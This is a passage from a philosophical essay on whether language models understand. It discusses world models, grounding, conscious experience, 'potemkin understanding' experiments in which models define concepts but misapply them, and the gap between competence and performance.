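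Images help most where the account based on a word's role is weakest. A model trained to match pictures with captions gives similar vectors to the word "strawberry" and to photographs of strawberries. If "red" and "green" were swapped throughout its vocabulary, it would mismatch millions of pictures. But Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that images are either necessary or sufficient for referential grounding. The usual training rewards a model for matching each caption to the picture it came with, whether or not the caption is true of the scene, and that match is still a relation between two kinds of data.

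Feedback from action makes more of a difference. When a model writes a program, whether it crashes doesn't depend on what people have written about such programs or on what a rater believes. If the crash happens during training, the reward depends on the facts, and internal states can survive because they track those facts. If it happens only after training, the error message gives the model new information about the world but doesn't change its weights, so on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account it gives none of the model's states a new function.

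This contact with the world is narrow, because much of it is with software and a web search mostly returns more text. A language model still depends on what people wrote for information about Napoleon, electrons and the price of bread in 1789, as nearly all people do. Chen and colleagues point out that the recent practice of training on text written by other models can improve performance while weakening the causal link to the world, and that repeating the process can ruin the model.

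Giving a model images as well as text does not by itself turn internal states that correlate with the world into representations of it. Images would leave as many unused patterns in the network as text does, so researchers still have to show, for each internal state, that the model uses it and that the model's success depends on the state being accurate.

Chatbots' ability to process photographs also leaves the Chinese Room argument unaffected. Searle considered a version in which the program controls a robot with a camera and motors. He replied that the man in the room would receive more symbols, some of them from the camera, and send out others that happened to move the robot's arms, but would understand no more than before. The systems reply applies to this version just as it did to the original, so neither those who accepted that reply in 1980 nor those who found Searle's argument convincing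 have a new reason to change their minds.

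## Is having a world model enough for understanding?

Even if some of a language model's internal states represent the world, a critic can still deny that the model understands anything, because representation may be only one part of understanding. Defenders of a model-based account therefore have to explain which representations amount to understanding, and why. Beckmann and Queloz make the most detailed attempt to do this.

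### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as a grasp of connections. They distinguish three tiers by what a system connects, and match each tier to a kind of structure that researchers have found inside neural networks.

Beckmann and Queloz describe conceptual understanding as connecting the different forms in which a thing can appear. Their main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Another team found a feature for eyes that responds to the word in several languages, to the colon in the typed face ":)", and to computer code that draws eyes. Having a concept also involves connecting it to the concepts that help define it. Grasping "bachelor" requires connecting it to "man" and "unmarried", and Beckmann and Queloz think a language model does something similar when its "cat" feature activates features for mammals and fur.

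State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts in the way the world happens to connect them. The concept of the Golden Gate Bridge doesn't imply that it opened in 1937, so a model has to learn this as a separate fact. In the simplest case, it could store the fact as one large weight between a unit for the bridge and a unit for the date, though real models spread each feature over many units. When a version of Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" make every sport more likely, while the name favours basketball and suppresses the others. Facts stored this way stay fixed once training ends. Beckmann and Queloz cite Othello-GPT's internal board as evidence that a network can also track changing facts. They found that the network's directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, roughly reproducing the grid, but they did not test whether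 the network uses this arrangement.

Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that generates them. Beckmann and Queloz use the induction head as an example of a mechanism that falls short of this. When a text contains "Michael Jordan", one part of the network marks "Jordan" as the token that followed "Michael". When "Michael" appears again, another part finds the mark and copies "Jordan". This procedure is general enough to work on random tokens, but it doesn't connect any facts. The modular addition circuit, by contrast, replaced thousands of stored sums with one rule that connects them. Beckmann and Queloz argue that it meets the main conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding: it relies on true identities, unifies many facts, compresses them, and extends to new cases. They call this understanding "crystallized" because the rule is fixed after training.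 They treat whether a model can find a new principle for a new kind of problem as a separate question.

The three tiers allow for partial understanding, since a system can have the concepts and facts of a subject without its principles. But the evidence is weaker for the higher tiers. The evidence for features comes from a large commercial model, the evidence for changing facts comes from a board game, and the best example of a principle comes from a network that only does addition. Researchers have found general procedures in large models too. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku compares the number of characters written so far with the length of the line to determine when to start a new one. But this procedure is much more limited than a principle of physics or law.

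### A computer made of dominoes

Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that a world model is not enough for human-level understanding, but they don't claim that AI systems can't understand. They use "world model" to mean a representation that tracks objects, their states, and the rules by which those states change.

The first example comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes. Each domino springs back up shortly after it falls, so a chain can carry one signal after another. Chains can also fork, join and loop, which is enough to run a program that tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, you line up 641 dominoes and tip over the first. The machine then tries possible divisors one by one. If it finds one, the dominoes fall along a chain called the divisor stretch; otherwise, they fall along the prime stretch.

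Because 641 is prime, the dominoes in the divisor stretch never fall. Someone with a perfect world model of the dominoes could explain that a particular one stayed up because its neighbour never fell, that the neighbour stayed up because its own neighbour never fell, and so on back to the start. Gupta and Pruthi argue that this misses the real explanation, that 641 is prime. Physics World's *going loopy over consciousness*, a review of Hofstadter's book, calls this the most fundamental explanation of why the domino is still standing.

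The person who tracks the dominoes does understand something, because she could work out what the machine would do if someone glued one of them to the table. A number theorist who knew nothing about the layout could not. But the number theorist can tell without any simulation that the divisor stretch would also stay up for 643 and would fall for 642, and that a machine made of gears would give the same answers if it ran the same test. The tracker could get the results for 642 and 643 only by following every fall, and she still wouldn't see that 641 and 643 are both prime. So a complete world model of the dominoes is not enough to understand the computation they carry out, though some other world model might be.

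The domino machine itself poses a harder problem for Beckmann and Queloz. It follows one general procedure that gives the right answer for any number its builders have enough dominoes for, including numbers nobody has tried. This is close to what they describe as principled understanding, yet hardly anyone would say the dominoes understand prime numbers.

They could reply that people designed the machine, so any grasp of primes belonged to the designers, whereas the modular addition network learned its rule during training. But this reply makes understanding depend partly on a system's history. If engineers built an exact copy of the trained network by hand, anyone who thinks understanding depends only on what is inside a system would have to reach the same verdict on the copy and the original.

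A more promising reply is that understanding a principle requires connecting it to other things the system can represent and do. Someone who understands prime numbers can use them to simplify a fraction or to explain why 23 chairs won't form a rectangle with more than one row. The domino machine can only send a wave down one chain or the other. This requirement distinguishes the machine from a person, but it also counts against the claim that the modular addition network understands its rule, because the network can't use the rule for anything else either.

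### Checking a proof

Gupta and Pruthi's second example concerns mathematical proofs. A world model of a proof, as they describe it, would treat each line as a state and each logical step as a move from one state to the next. A system with such a model could confirm that every step is valid. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that most people also want to know why the steps come in that order before they say they understand a proof. Until they know, the steps seem to them "engendered by caprice".

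A famous case is Don Zagier's one-sentence proof, from 1990, that every prime number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For example, 641 is 25² + 4². For a prime p of this kind, the proof considers all triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) for which

x² + 4yz = p

When p is 13, there are three triples, (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Zagier gives a rule that sorts the triples into pairs and always leaves exactly one over. Here it pairs the last two and leaves (1, 1, 3). The number of triples is therefore odd, so a second rule, which pairs triples by swapping y and z, must also leave at least one over. A triple is left over only if the swap doesn't change it, which means y = z. For that triple, p = x² + 4y² = x² + (2y)², a sum of two squares. When p is 13, the triple is (3, 1, 1), and 13 = 3² + 2².

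Anyone who can do algebra can check all this, but nothing in the proof explains where the first rule came from. The rule has three cases, one of which turns (x, y, z) into (x + 2z, z, y − x − z) when x is less than y − z. Gupta and Pruthi note that many mathematicians can easily verify the proof but struggle to understand it. They draw on the philosopher Jeremy Avigad, who says that someone who understands a proof can pick out its key step, explain why its steps are natural, and outline its strategy. A system that only tracks whether steps are valid can't do any of these things.

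They are right about such a system, but it models only the proof's steps, not the triples the proof is about. A world model of the triples would represent how each rule sorts them, and a system that could use it could explain that the odd number matters because it forces the second rule to leave a triple over. The system still might not be able to explain how anyone thought of the first rule. Avigad's criteria are also abilities, so the example supports a hybrid account, which requires both a world model and the ability to use it, at least as well as it supports giving up on world models.

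### Bohr's atom

The last example is about physical theories. When hydrogen gas is hot enough to glow, it gives off light at a few sharply defined wavelengths, whereas classical physics predicted a continuous spread. In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that an electron can move around the nucleus only in certain orbits, and that it gives off light when it jumps from an outer orbit to an inner one. The frequency f of the light depends on the difference in energy between the two orbits:

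hf = E(outer) − E(inner)

where h is Planck's constant. A jump from the third orbit to the second, for instance, releases about 1.9 electronvolts, which gives red light with a wavelength of about 656 nanometres. Since only certain orbits are possible, only certain differences are possible, and the light forms separate lines.

The philosopher Karl Popper held that to understand a theory, one must know the problem it was meant to solve. Someone who can picture electrons jumping between orbits in Bohr's model of the atom, but has never heard of the spectral lines it was developed to explain, will find the restriction to certain orbits arbitrary. Gupta and Pruthi conclude that being able to picture what a theory describes is not the same as understanding it.

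This example shows less than the other two because it is about understanding Bohr's theory, not the atom. Almost by definition, nobody can understand a theory as the solution to a problem without knowing the problem. But a student could learn modern quantum mechanics without hearing of Bohr and understand hydrogen better than he did in 1913.

### Adding the explanation to the model

Gupta and Pruthi reject an obvious reply to all three examples, which is that a world model could include more. It could include the fact that 641 is prime and connect it to the dominoes, or include the strategy of a proof or the lines that Bohr wanted to explain. They argue that if a world model can include anything, its defenders can answer every counterexample by adding another state, so no example could count against them. They also think the reply is circular, because it amounts to saying that world models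 capture understanding "if we put understanding into the states".

This is a good objection to the general thesis that understanding always consists in having some world model, but it is much less effective against claims about a particular system. Suppose researchers claim that a network trained to predict the dominoes represents whether the number is prime. They could train a probe to read this from the network's activations, and then change "prime" to "not prime" while the network processes 641. A new prediction of a wave down the divisor stretch would support the claim, and an unchanged prediction would count against it. The claim is therefore falsifiable, as long as the researchers say in advance what they are looking for.

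Gupta and Pruthi do establish that we learn little about how much a system understands from the fact that it has a world model until we know what the model includes. A system can represent everything that happens in some domain without representing why it happens. Beckmann and Queloz can accept this, because they place tracking facts on their second tier and grasping principles on their third. The domino example is therefore not a problem for them, though it is for anyone who thinks that understanding Othello is just tracking the board.

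### Models that don't guide behaviour

A world model, in the sense used here, has to guide the system's behaviour. This requirement counts against attributing a world model to the person in Chen and colleagues' example, whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it. But the requirement doesn't settle how much behaviour the model has to guide. A student may use the fact that metal expands when heated to answer an exam question, but never think of running hot water over a stuck jar lid.

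Chen and colleagues ask whether it is enough for a world model to be effective in a narrow set of tasks, and whether requiring it to be effective at all tacitly assumes an ability-based account. To some extent it does. If two systems contain the same map and only one uses it, the map alone can't be what makes that one understand. But whether a system uses its map is a fact about how its parts affect one another, not a test score, and researchers can check it by changing the map. Dr Decode can therefore accept the requirement without agreeing with Dr Benchmark.

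In language models, a good mechanism is more likely to compete with other mechanisms than to go unused. Beckmann and Queloz compare a model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise and mostly work alone. A mechanism that embodies the right principle may determine one answer, and a shortcut the next. They conclude that even broad success is a poor reason to trust a model as we trust a person who relies on a few principles, because the success doesn't show which mechanisms produced it. But a mechanism that determines only some answers still guides part of the model's behaviour, so this requirement is a matter of degree.

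### Knowledge for a task and knowledge of the world

In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul start from what language models can do and ask how much knowledge of the world these abilities involve. They use the term "instrumental knowledge" for what a system knows by virtue of its abilities. Ordinary text contains examples of many tasks. "TL;DR" often comes before a summary, and an English sentence next to its French equivalent is an example of translation. To predict the next token, a model may learn to recognise which task is under way and answer accordingly. Worldly knowledge also requires the system to use a world model to grasp what a sentence is about.

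Yildirim and Paul illustrate the difference with two questions they asked GPT-4 ten times each in 2023. The first was whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and GPT-4 chose the ball on the box every time. The second asked the same about a sphere and a cube, and GPT-4 said eight times that balancing the cube on the sphere is easier. Someone who pictured the objects would have given the same answer to both. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 may have compared how plausible the phrases were, which works for common phrases but fails for rarer ones. Two questions to an old model can't show how current models work, but they show how a right answer can come from either kind of knowledge.

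Yildirim and Paul think that instrumental knowledge can include more or less worldly knowledge, with no sharp boundary between the two. A model's weights can't hold all of its training text, so training has to compress it. One efficient way to compress descriptions of falling objects is to represent how objects fall. But there are other ways, and a detailed world model takes a lot of computation, so they expect training to produce world models only as detailed as the most common tasks require. For instance, predicting whether spilled water will run left or right takes a much cruder simulation than predicting its exact path. On this view, the more detailed a model's representations are, the more worldly knowledge it has.

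People also leave details out of their world models. Yildirim and Paul describe a theory that someone planning a route through a maze represents only the walls that affect the plan. A coarse world model therefore doesn't by itself show that a system knows nothing about the world.

Yildirim and Paul expect most of what language models know to be instrumental, with limited worldly knowledge mixed in. Few parts of the world are as neatly labelled or as thoroughly described as Othello-GPT's board. Yildirim and Paul avoid the word "understanding", but ask at the end whether understanding could be analysed as worldly knowledge. If it could, a system with limited worldly knowledge would have partial understanding.

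Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, reject the whole approach. They object, among other things, that it treats language models as agents when they are only models. A map of Toronto contains a lot of information about the streets, but the person reading it is the one who knows the way. If a language model is like the map, no amount of detail would give it knowledge.

The comparison is imperfect because a map does nothing with its contents, whereas Othello-GPT uses its internal board to choose moves. A critic can answer that using information doesn't make something an agent, since a thermostat also uses its temperature reading. An agent might also need goals of its own, for example. But the critic has to explain why goals matter to understanding as well as to agency. Kelp's imaginary being who knows everything and does nothing seems to understand a great deal without pursuing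 any goals.

### Does understanding require experience?

Some philosophers think a system could have the right representations, use them well, and still not understand, because it has no conscious experience. Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, gives the example of a person who sees no colours. She may believe that ripe tomatoes are red, but she doesn't grasp this fact. On the inferential theory, grasping a fact depends on its role in one's reasoning. On the phenomenal theory, which Bourget defends, it depends on conscious experience. She could learn to infer everything that others infer from a tomato's colour, such as that it is ripe or matches a fire engine, so the inferential theory has trouble explaining what she lacks.

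Chen and colleagues describe a similar argument that doesn't depend on colour. Someone may know that the Sun has 1.3 million times the volume of the Earth, but seem to understand this much better once she sees a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. The inferential theory handles this case better. The cube root of 1.3 million is about 109, so the Sun is only about 109 times as wide as the Earth, and seeing the two objects makes this obvious to someone who hadn't worked it out. If she had already drawn every such conclusion, it isn't clear what else seeing them would help her understand. Some people report that they can't form mental images, and nobody takes this to show that they can't understand astronomy.

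Experience can also change how much a fact matters to someone. Boston University's *Grasping* gives the example of Americans who already believed war was horrific, but came closer to grasping its horrors when they watched footage from Vietnam. McSweeney (2023), in *Why Mary left her room*, points out that our beliefs often don't move us to act until we experience what they are about. She holds that grasping is not a kind of knowledge and the two are separate aims of inquiry. If so, a system without experience would miss grasping but could still achieve knowledge. Chen and colleagues likewise raise the possibility that experience provides a different kind of understanding, which non-conscious beings could never have.

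The argument is strongest for understanding other people. To understand a friend's grief fully, we plausibly have to put ourselves in his position and feel some of what he feels. Imagine a widower who still sets two places for dinner. A system without experience might represent why he does it and correctly predict that he would be upset if a visitor cleared one away. It would then understand a good deal about him, but not what those evenings are like for him.

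A common reply is that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. Many people feel that they understand how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. This is a good reason not to identify understanding with a feeling of insight, but it doesn't address Bourget's example or the example of grief, which concern the experience of red or of grief, not the feeling of understanding. A better reply, drawing on a suggestion by Chen and colleagues, is that experiencing love may be the only way to build an internal model of it, but the understanding would still lie in the model and not in the experience. If the same is true of grief, a system without experience fails to understand grief only because it lacks the model, and it would understand grief if it could acquire the model another way.

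Chen and colleagues also suggest that experience may explain some of the appeal of Searle's Chinese Room. A Chinese speaker reading Chinese presumably has a different experience from the man in the room following the rulebook, and this may be part of why we say that only the speaker understands. If so, the thought experiment gives us little reason to deny that the room understands, unless understanding requires experience.

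### Which requirements allow a partial verdict?

Chen and colleagues say that every requirement they discuss, including experience, can be met to different degrees. That is true of systems that meet a requirement to some extent, but each requirement also has a threshold below which a system does not meet it at all.

| If understanding requires… | A system meets it partly if… | A system fails it completely if… |
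|---|---|---|
| Representing the facts | it represents some of them, or represents them roughly | none of its states represents them |
| Grasping principles | its rules cover some of the facts | it has only unconnected facts |
| A model that guides behaviour | the model guides some tasks, or sometimes loses to shortcuts | the model has no effect on what it does |
| A causal connection to the thing | the connection is indirect, as when it has read about strawberries but never seen one | there is no connection |
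| Being an agent | it is unclear what would count | it is only a model |
| Conscious experience | it has some of the relevant experiences, such as seeing strawberries but not tasting them | it has no experience |

The experiments on networks already provide examples in the middle column for the first three requirements. Someone who requires only these can therefore conclude that models partly understand, and has to decide how much is enough. Agency and experience work differently. If understanding requires experience and language models have none, then they understand nothing, and a more accurate world model would not bring them any closer to understanding. There is no widely accepted way to measure experience, so someone who holds this view can't be sure that models understand nothing.

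If only some kinds of understanding require experience, a language model that has no experiences could partly understand why bereaved people behave as they do without understanding at all what grief is like.

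## Do contradictory answers show that a model does not understand?

Many people doubt that language models understand anything because of how the models behave rather than what is inside them. A chatbot can explain a rule clearly and break it in the next line, which we would find baffling in a person. Concluding that the explanation was empty assumes that right and wrong answers mean the same thing from a language model as they do from a person.

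### Why exams work for people

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that an exam can test a person's understanding only because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will define a haiku incorrectly and make the same mistake in every haiku she writes, so one well-chosen question is enough to reveal the misunderstanding.

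To make this precise, they define an interpretation of a concept as a function f. It takes any text relevant to the concept, such as a poem, and returns 1 if the text is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it isn't. Only one interpretation, f*, is correct. A keystone is a smallest set S of questions such that, for every interpretation f that a person could have,

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

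Suppose people misunderstood haikus in only two ways, by thinking that the middle line has eight syllables or that any three-line poem is a haiku. Both groups would accept a poem of five, eight and five syllables as a haiku. Anyone who rejects it must therefore have the correct interpretation, so the single question of whether this poem is a haiku is a keystone.

A language model might reject the same poem and still accept a limerick, because it might have an interpretation that no person has. It would then pass the test without having the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, façades that looked like real settlements. The argument alone doesn't establish that any model is like this, but it explains why GPT-4's bar exam score is hard to interpret, since the exam's questions are keystones for people and may not be for GPT-4.

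### Defining a concept and using it

To find out whether models do misunderstand in unfamiliar ways, the researchers tested seven of them, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases, and treated a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Whenever a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers checked whether it could also use it:

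| Task | Example | Reported failure rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words are a slant rhyme | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | Invent a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Fill a gap in a poem so that it becomes a haiku | 0.40 | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to fill in the last word of the third line of a four-line ABAB poem. The first, second and fourth lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out", as "about" does. GPT-4o chose "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said that it doesn't.

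GPT-4o could therefore state everything it needed to reject its own answer. "Soft" sounds a little like "frost" and "lost", so the neighbouring lines may have influenced the choice. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers. That seems too strong, since someone filling in the blank in a hurry might do it, though she would probably notice when she read the poem aloud. Sound is also hard to learn from text, but GPT-4o made a similar mistake in geometry. It correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, then suggested 4 as the missing side of a triangle whose other sides were 7 and 2.

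A model that fails such tests might have a mistaken but consistent idea of the concept, like the person who counts eight syllables, or it might apply the concept one way when it writes and another way when it judges. To find out which, the researchers asked nine models to produce five examples and five non-examples of each concept. They then showed each model its own output in a separate query and asked whether it was an example of the concept. The incoherence score is twice the share of cases in which the model disagreed with itself, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 is the score random answers would give. The average was 0.22, but scores varied widely. GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning it contradicted itself about a third of the time, while o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 0.03.

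In another test, models that had answered an exam question correctly wrote new questions about the same concept, then answered them and graded their own answers. One model wrote a question asking how two people are related if the grandfather of one person's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins", then marked the answer wrong. A disagreement like this means that either the answer or the grade is wrong, but the test misses cases where a model marks its own wrong answer as correct. The researchers therefore treat the rate of disagreement, which averaged 31% before they doubled it to 0.62, as a lower bound on how often models fail.

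### Problems with the failure rates

People can also define concepts they can't apply. Many students who memorise definitions for exams could recite what a Nash equilibrium is without being able to find one. Mancoridis and colleagues think that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the models' mistakes, but they support this with selected examples and did not give people the same test. Without human results, we can't tell how much larger the gap between defining and applying is in models.

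They concede that one correct definition may be too little evidence of understanding, since we might want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before we believed she understood it. So they also required several correct classifications along with the definition, and found that this improved later performance only modestly. However, they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then answered ten more questions correctly. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

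Some of the tasks were hard for reasons that have little to do with the concept being tested. One task was to create a game in which a player's equilibrium strategy is to choose the first action with an exact probability, such as 0.3. An economics student might understand the concept and still need pencil and paper to do this. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 failed no generation tasks on psychological biases.

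Other questions may not have had a clear right answer. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 9% of the examples from game theory but 41% of the examples of psychological biases. For the biases, three psychologists judged Reddit posts, for instance on whether the writer showed naive cynicism, and the majority view counted as correct. Some of the model's errors on these examples may therefore be reasonable disagreements.

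The scaling also makes the results easy to misread. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions is wrong half the time, and doubling this gives a failure rate of 1, so guessing counts as complete failure. This is reasonable, because lucky guesses deserve no credit. But the researchers doubled only the classification rate. Models gave a smaller share of wrong answers when classifying examples than when producing them, yet a reader of the first two rows of the table might think the opposite.

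Finally, the formal definition leaves no room for partial understanding, because a model either has the correct interpretation, f*, or doesn't. A model that answers the keystone correctly but gets one other question wrong has potemkin understanding. If the definition also applied to people, someone who understood haikus well but once miscounted the syllables in "fire" would have it too.

### Has the gap shrunk?

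The closest thing to a replication comes from Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts drawn from existing benchmarks. As before, each model produced something and then judged it, but there were twelve kinds of test. They adjusted the scores for guessing:

adjusted agreement = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

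Adjusted agreement averaged 0.89 when models had to produce a valid example of a concept and then recognise it, and 0.67 when the example had to be invalid. Subtracting these figures from 1 makes them comparable with the earlier incoherence scores and gives 0.11 and 0.33, or 0.22 on average, the same as in 2025. This is no sign of progress, but it doesn't prove that nothing has changed, because the concepts and most of the models were different. Agreement did not rise steadily from one model to the next. GPT-5 did better on both tests than GPT-5.2, although the samples were small. All ten models are older than the best models of late 2026.

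Some of the disagreements are weak evidence about understanding. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then tries to answer it. GPT-5.2 scored only 0.13, but a model that understood the concept could still fail by rewriting the question badly. Mancoridis and Hitzig also warn that they couldn't fully separate inconsistency from a tendency to say yes, which might explain why models did worse with invalid examples.

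Their most surprising result is that consistency isn't necessarily a good sign. Across the ten models, the more consistent ones also repeated more mistakes from a set of medical errors that doctors had confirmed. This correlation is based on few models, and within any one model, greater consistency about a concept did not predict more mistakes about it. Still, it makes sense that a model can be both consistent and wrong. A model that gives incomplete medical advice and then approves it is consistent, just as someone who always counts eight syllables is.

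Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were among the most coherent in the 2025 experiments. DeepSeek-R1 had an incoherence score of 0.04, compared with 0.13 for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason this way. Yet R1 was no better than V3 at generating examples and was worse at editing them. Reasoning therefore seems to have improved R1's consistency more than its ability to apply the concepts it had defined.

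*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) found more improvement in a different setting, a game in which competing sellers choose where to locate. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases but carried one out in only 1 of 135 cases. The newer GPT-5-mini did better, and in one of the five conditions it described and carried out correct strategies equally often, in about 26% of cases each. The paper says this closes the gap, but its table lists a remaining gap of 14.8% for that condition. Apparently the model still sometimes described the right strategy without following it, and at other times followed one it hadn't described.

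### Lacking an ability and failing to show it

A tired but fluent English speaker may say "the list of names are long". She still knows the grammar and would correct the sentence if someone read it back to her. Linguists call her knowledge of the language competence and her actual use of it performance. A wrong answer from a language model could likewise mean that the model lacks an ability, or that something prevented it from using one. For example, other mechanisms in GPT-2 may override its syllogism circuit when the premises are false.

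To tell the difference, researchers can change the circumstances without teaching the model anything new. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, did this with short stories about what people know. Suppose a carton of milk in a shop has gone sour, and Ana puts it in her basket without opening it. Researchers might ask the model whether Ana knows the milk is sour, and separately whether she will pay for it or complain. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about people's mental states, but only 28.9% of those about what they would do next.

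Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have given 50%. The model was therefore making a systematic mistake. It apparently predicted what people would do if they knew what the reader knows, right after saying that they didn't. When the researchers added a reminder of the person's mental state to the prompt, accuracy on behaviour rose to 63.2%. The reminder contained little that the model couldn't already report, so much of the original failure came from not using information it had. But 63.2% is not far above chance, which suggests that the model applied the information poorly even with the reminder.

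Saxena and colleagues caution that a better score with a new prompt doesn't prove that the model already had everything it needed, because a prompt can supply help as well as remove an obstacle. Nor does a failure to recover prove that the ability is missing, since some other prompt might have worked. When they gave the model a solved question from a similar story, its score for predicting behaviour improved to 66.0%, but its score for judging whether people had acted reasonably fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. They tested only three fairly small models, so larger ones may do much better without any help.

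Models can also have the right answer and lose it. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) reports that a model's final answer can often be recovered from an early part of its reasoning, long before the model states it. On one set of programming problems, stopping reasoning models early raised their accuracy from 64.6% to 78.2%, because further reasoning had been spoiling plans that were correct at first. This suggests that some wrong answers do not reflect a lack of ability.

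### The case for full understanding

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that mistakes are no reason to deny that a model understands. They consider ChatGPT a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", with beliefs, goals and intentions. They start from what they think anyone can observe, which is that ChatGPT understands and answers the question when you ask it what the capital of France is.

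Cappelen and Dever derive the rest from connections between mental capacities. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably gives correct answers about a topic knows things about that topic, and believes what it knows. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. A system that can choose actions to reach its goals can reason. They claim only that each step is reasonable, not that these connections hold by definition.

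Some researchers call it a fallacy to infer from poor performance that a system has no mind. Eight-year-olds contradict themselves, make things up and ignore questions, yet nobody doubts that they understand language. Adults have well-documented biases, which psychologists treat as part of how people think rather than as evidence that people don't think.

A critic may answer that the models' errors are stranger than ours. ChatGPT could solve the puzzle about a farmer who must ferry a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river in a small boat. When Cappelen and Dever changed the puzzle so that everything fitted in the boat at once, it still gave the solution with several crossings. But when they told it to read carefully and not assume it knew the puzzle, it gave the solution with one crossing. They compare the model to a student who answers the question she expected. They also point out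 that a hollow mask looks like an ordinary face to us because our visual system developed among faces that bulge outwards. We don't conclude from this illusion, they add, that people can't see. A model's training may likewise determine which circumstances are normal for it, so a question that is easy for us may be abnormal for a model.

This reply is good, but it creates a problem for the rest of their argument. If models are so different from us that their strange errors don't mean what they would mean in a person, the same may be true of their good answers. We can usually tell that people understand a question from their good answers, because people who answer well are seldom confused in some hidden way. Mancoridis and colleagues say we can't assume this about models. So Cappelen and Dever seem to read models' successes by human standards but excuse their failures by other standards. *Chatbots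 Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) is sympathetic to some of their project, but also holds that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphic assumptions. If that is right, the opening observation is not neutral.

Cappelen and Dever accept that further evidence can overturn an observation. They deny that Eliza, the 1960s chatbot, understood anything, because its abilities were narrow and inflexible. Anyone could discover these limits by talking to Eliza for long enough. But Block's conversation machine would pass an hour of the same testing, and we would have to know how it worked to see that it was reading from a list. Cappelen and Dever think the answers to their questions don't depend on a model's inner workings, so it is hard to see how they could exclude Block's machine.

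Even if their argument succeeds, it doesn't show that models understand everything they talk about, or understand it well. "Full-blown" describes the range of mental capacities they attribute to ChatGPT. An eight-year-old also has beliefs, goals and a language, but may only partly understand fractions.

### Which errors count against understanding?

Cappelen and Dever suggest that what a failure shows depends on whether it fits a pattern. Suppose a bank robber hires a safecracker who fails to open the first safe. If he can open mechanical and digital locks but not biometric ones, the robber can credit him with that narrower ability and choose banks accordingly. If his failures follow no pattern, she can say only that he goes through the motions of cracking safes, which doesn't help her plan.

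An error pattern of the first kind is evidence of partial understanding. A model that partly understands haikus should classify new poems much better than chance, however the question is worded. Its mistakes should be more common in difficult cases, or should follow from a definite gap or false belief, such as that the middle line has eight syllables. Asking it to check its work, or reminding it of something it has just said, should often help. On average, the seven models did classify much better than chance, with about 72% correct where guessing would give 50%, although an average could hide some concepts that a model doesn't understand at all.

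The evidence would point to a lack of understanding if a model's success depended on a cue irrelevant to the concept, as BERT's did on the word "not", and fell to chance once researchers removed the cue. It would also count against a model if it failed the easiest cases as often as the hardest, and if reminders, extra time and rewording made no difference. Researchers could then predict its behaviour as well by assuming that it can recite the definition as by assuming that it understands the concept. On an ability-based account, such a model would not understand the concept. On a model-based account, the errors would be strong evidence that it has no adequate representation of the concept, but researchers could still examine its internal representations to check whether it has one that it fails to use.

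## How does a language model's understanding differ from an expert's?

A language model might partly understand physics as a first-year student does, having learned some of what a physicist knows. Or it might have learned more facts than any physicist but organised them less well. Psychologists have studied how experts' knowledge differs from beginners', and their findings give us a more definite standard for models than "real" understanding.

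### Sorting physics problems

In 1981 Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser published the best-known of these studies. They asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had recently taken a mechanics course to group 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates tended to put problems about ramps in one pile and problems about springs in another. The doctoral students often put a ramp problem with a spring problem, because the same law solves both.

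Suppose one problem asks how fast a block is moving when it reaches the bottom of a smooth ramp of height h. Another asks how fast the block moves after a spring of stiffness k, compressed by a distance x, pushes it across a smooth table. If m is the block's mass, v its speed and g the acceleration due to gravity, the solutions are

mgh = ½mv² and ½kx² = ½mv²

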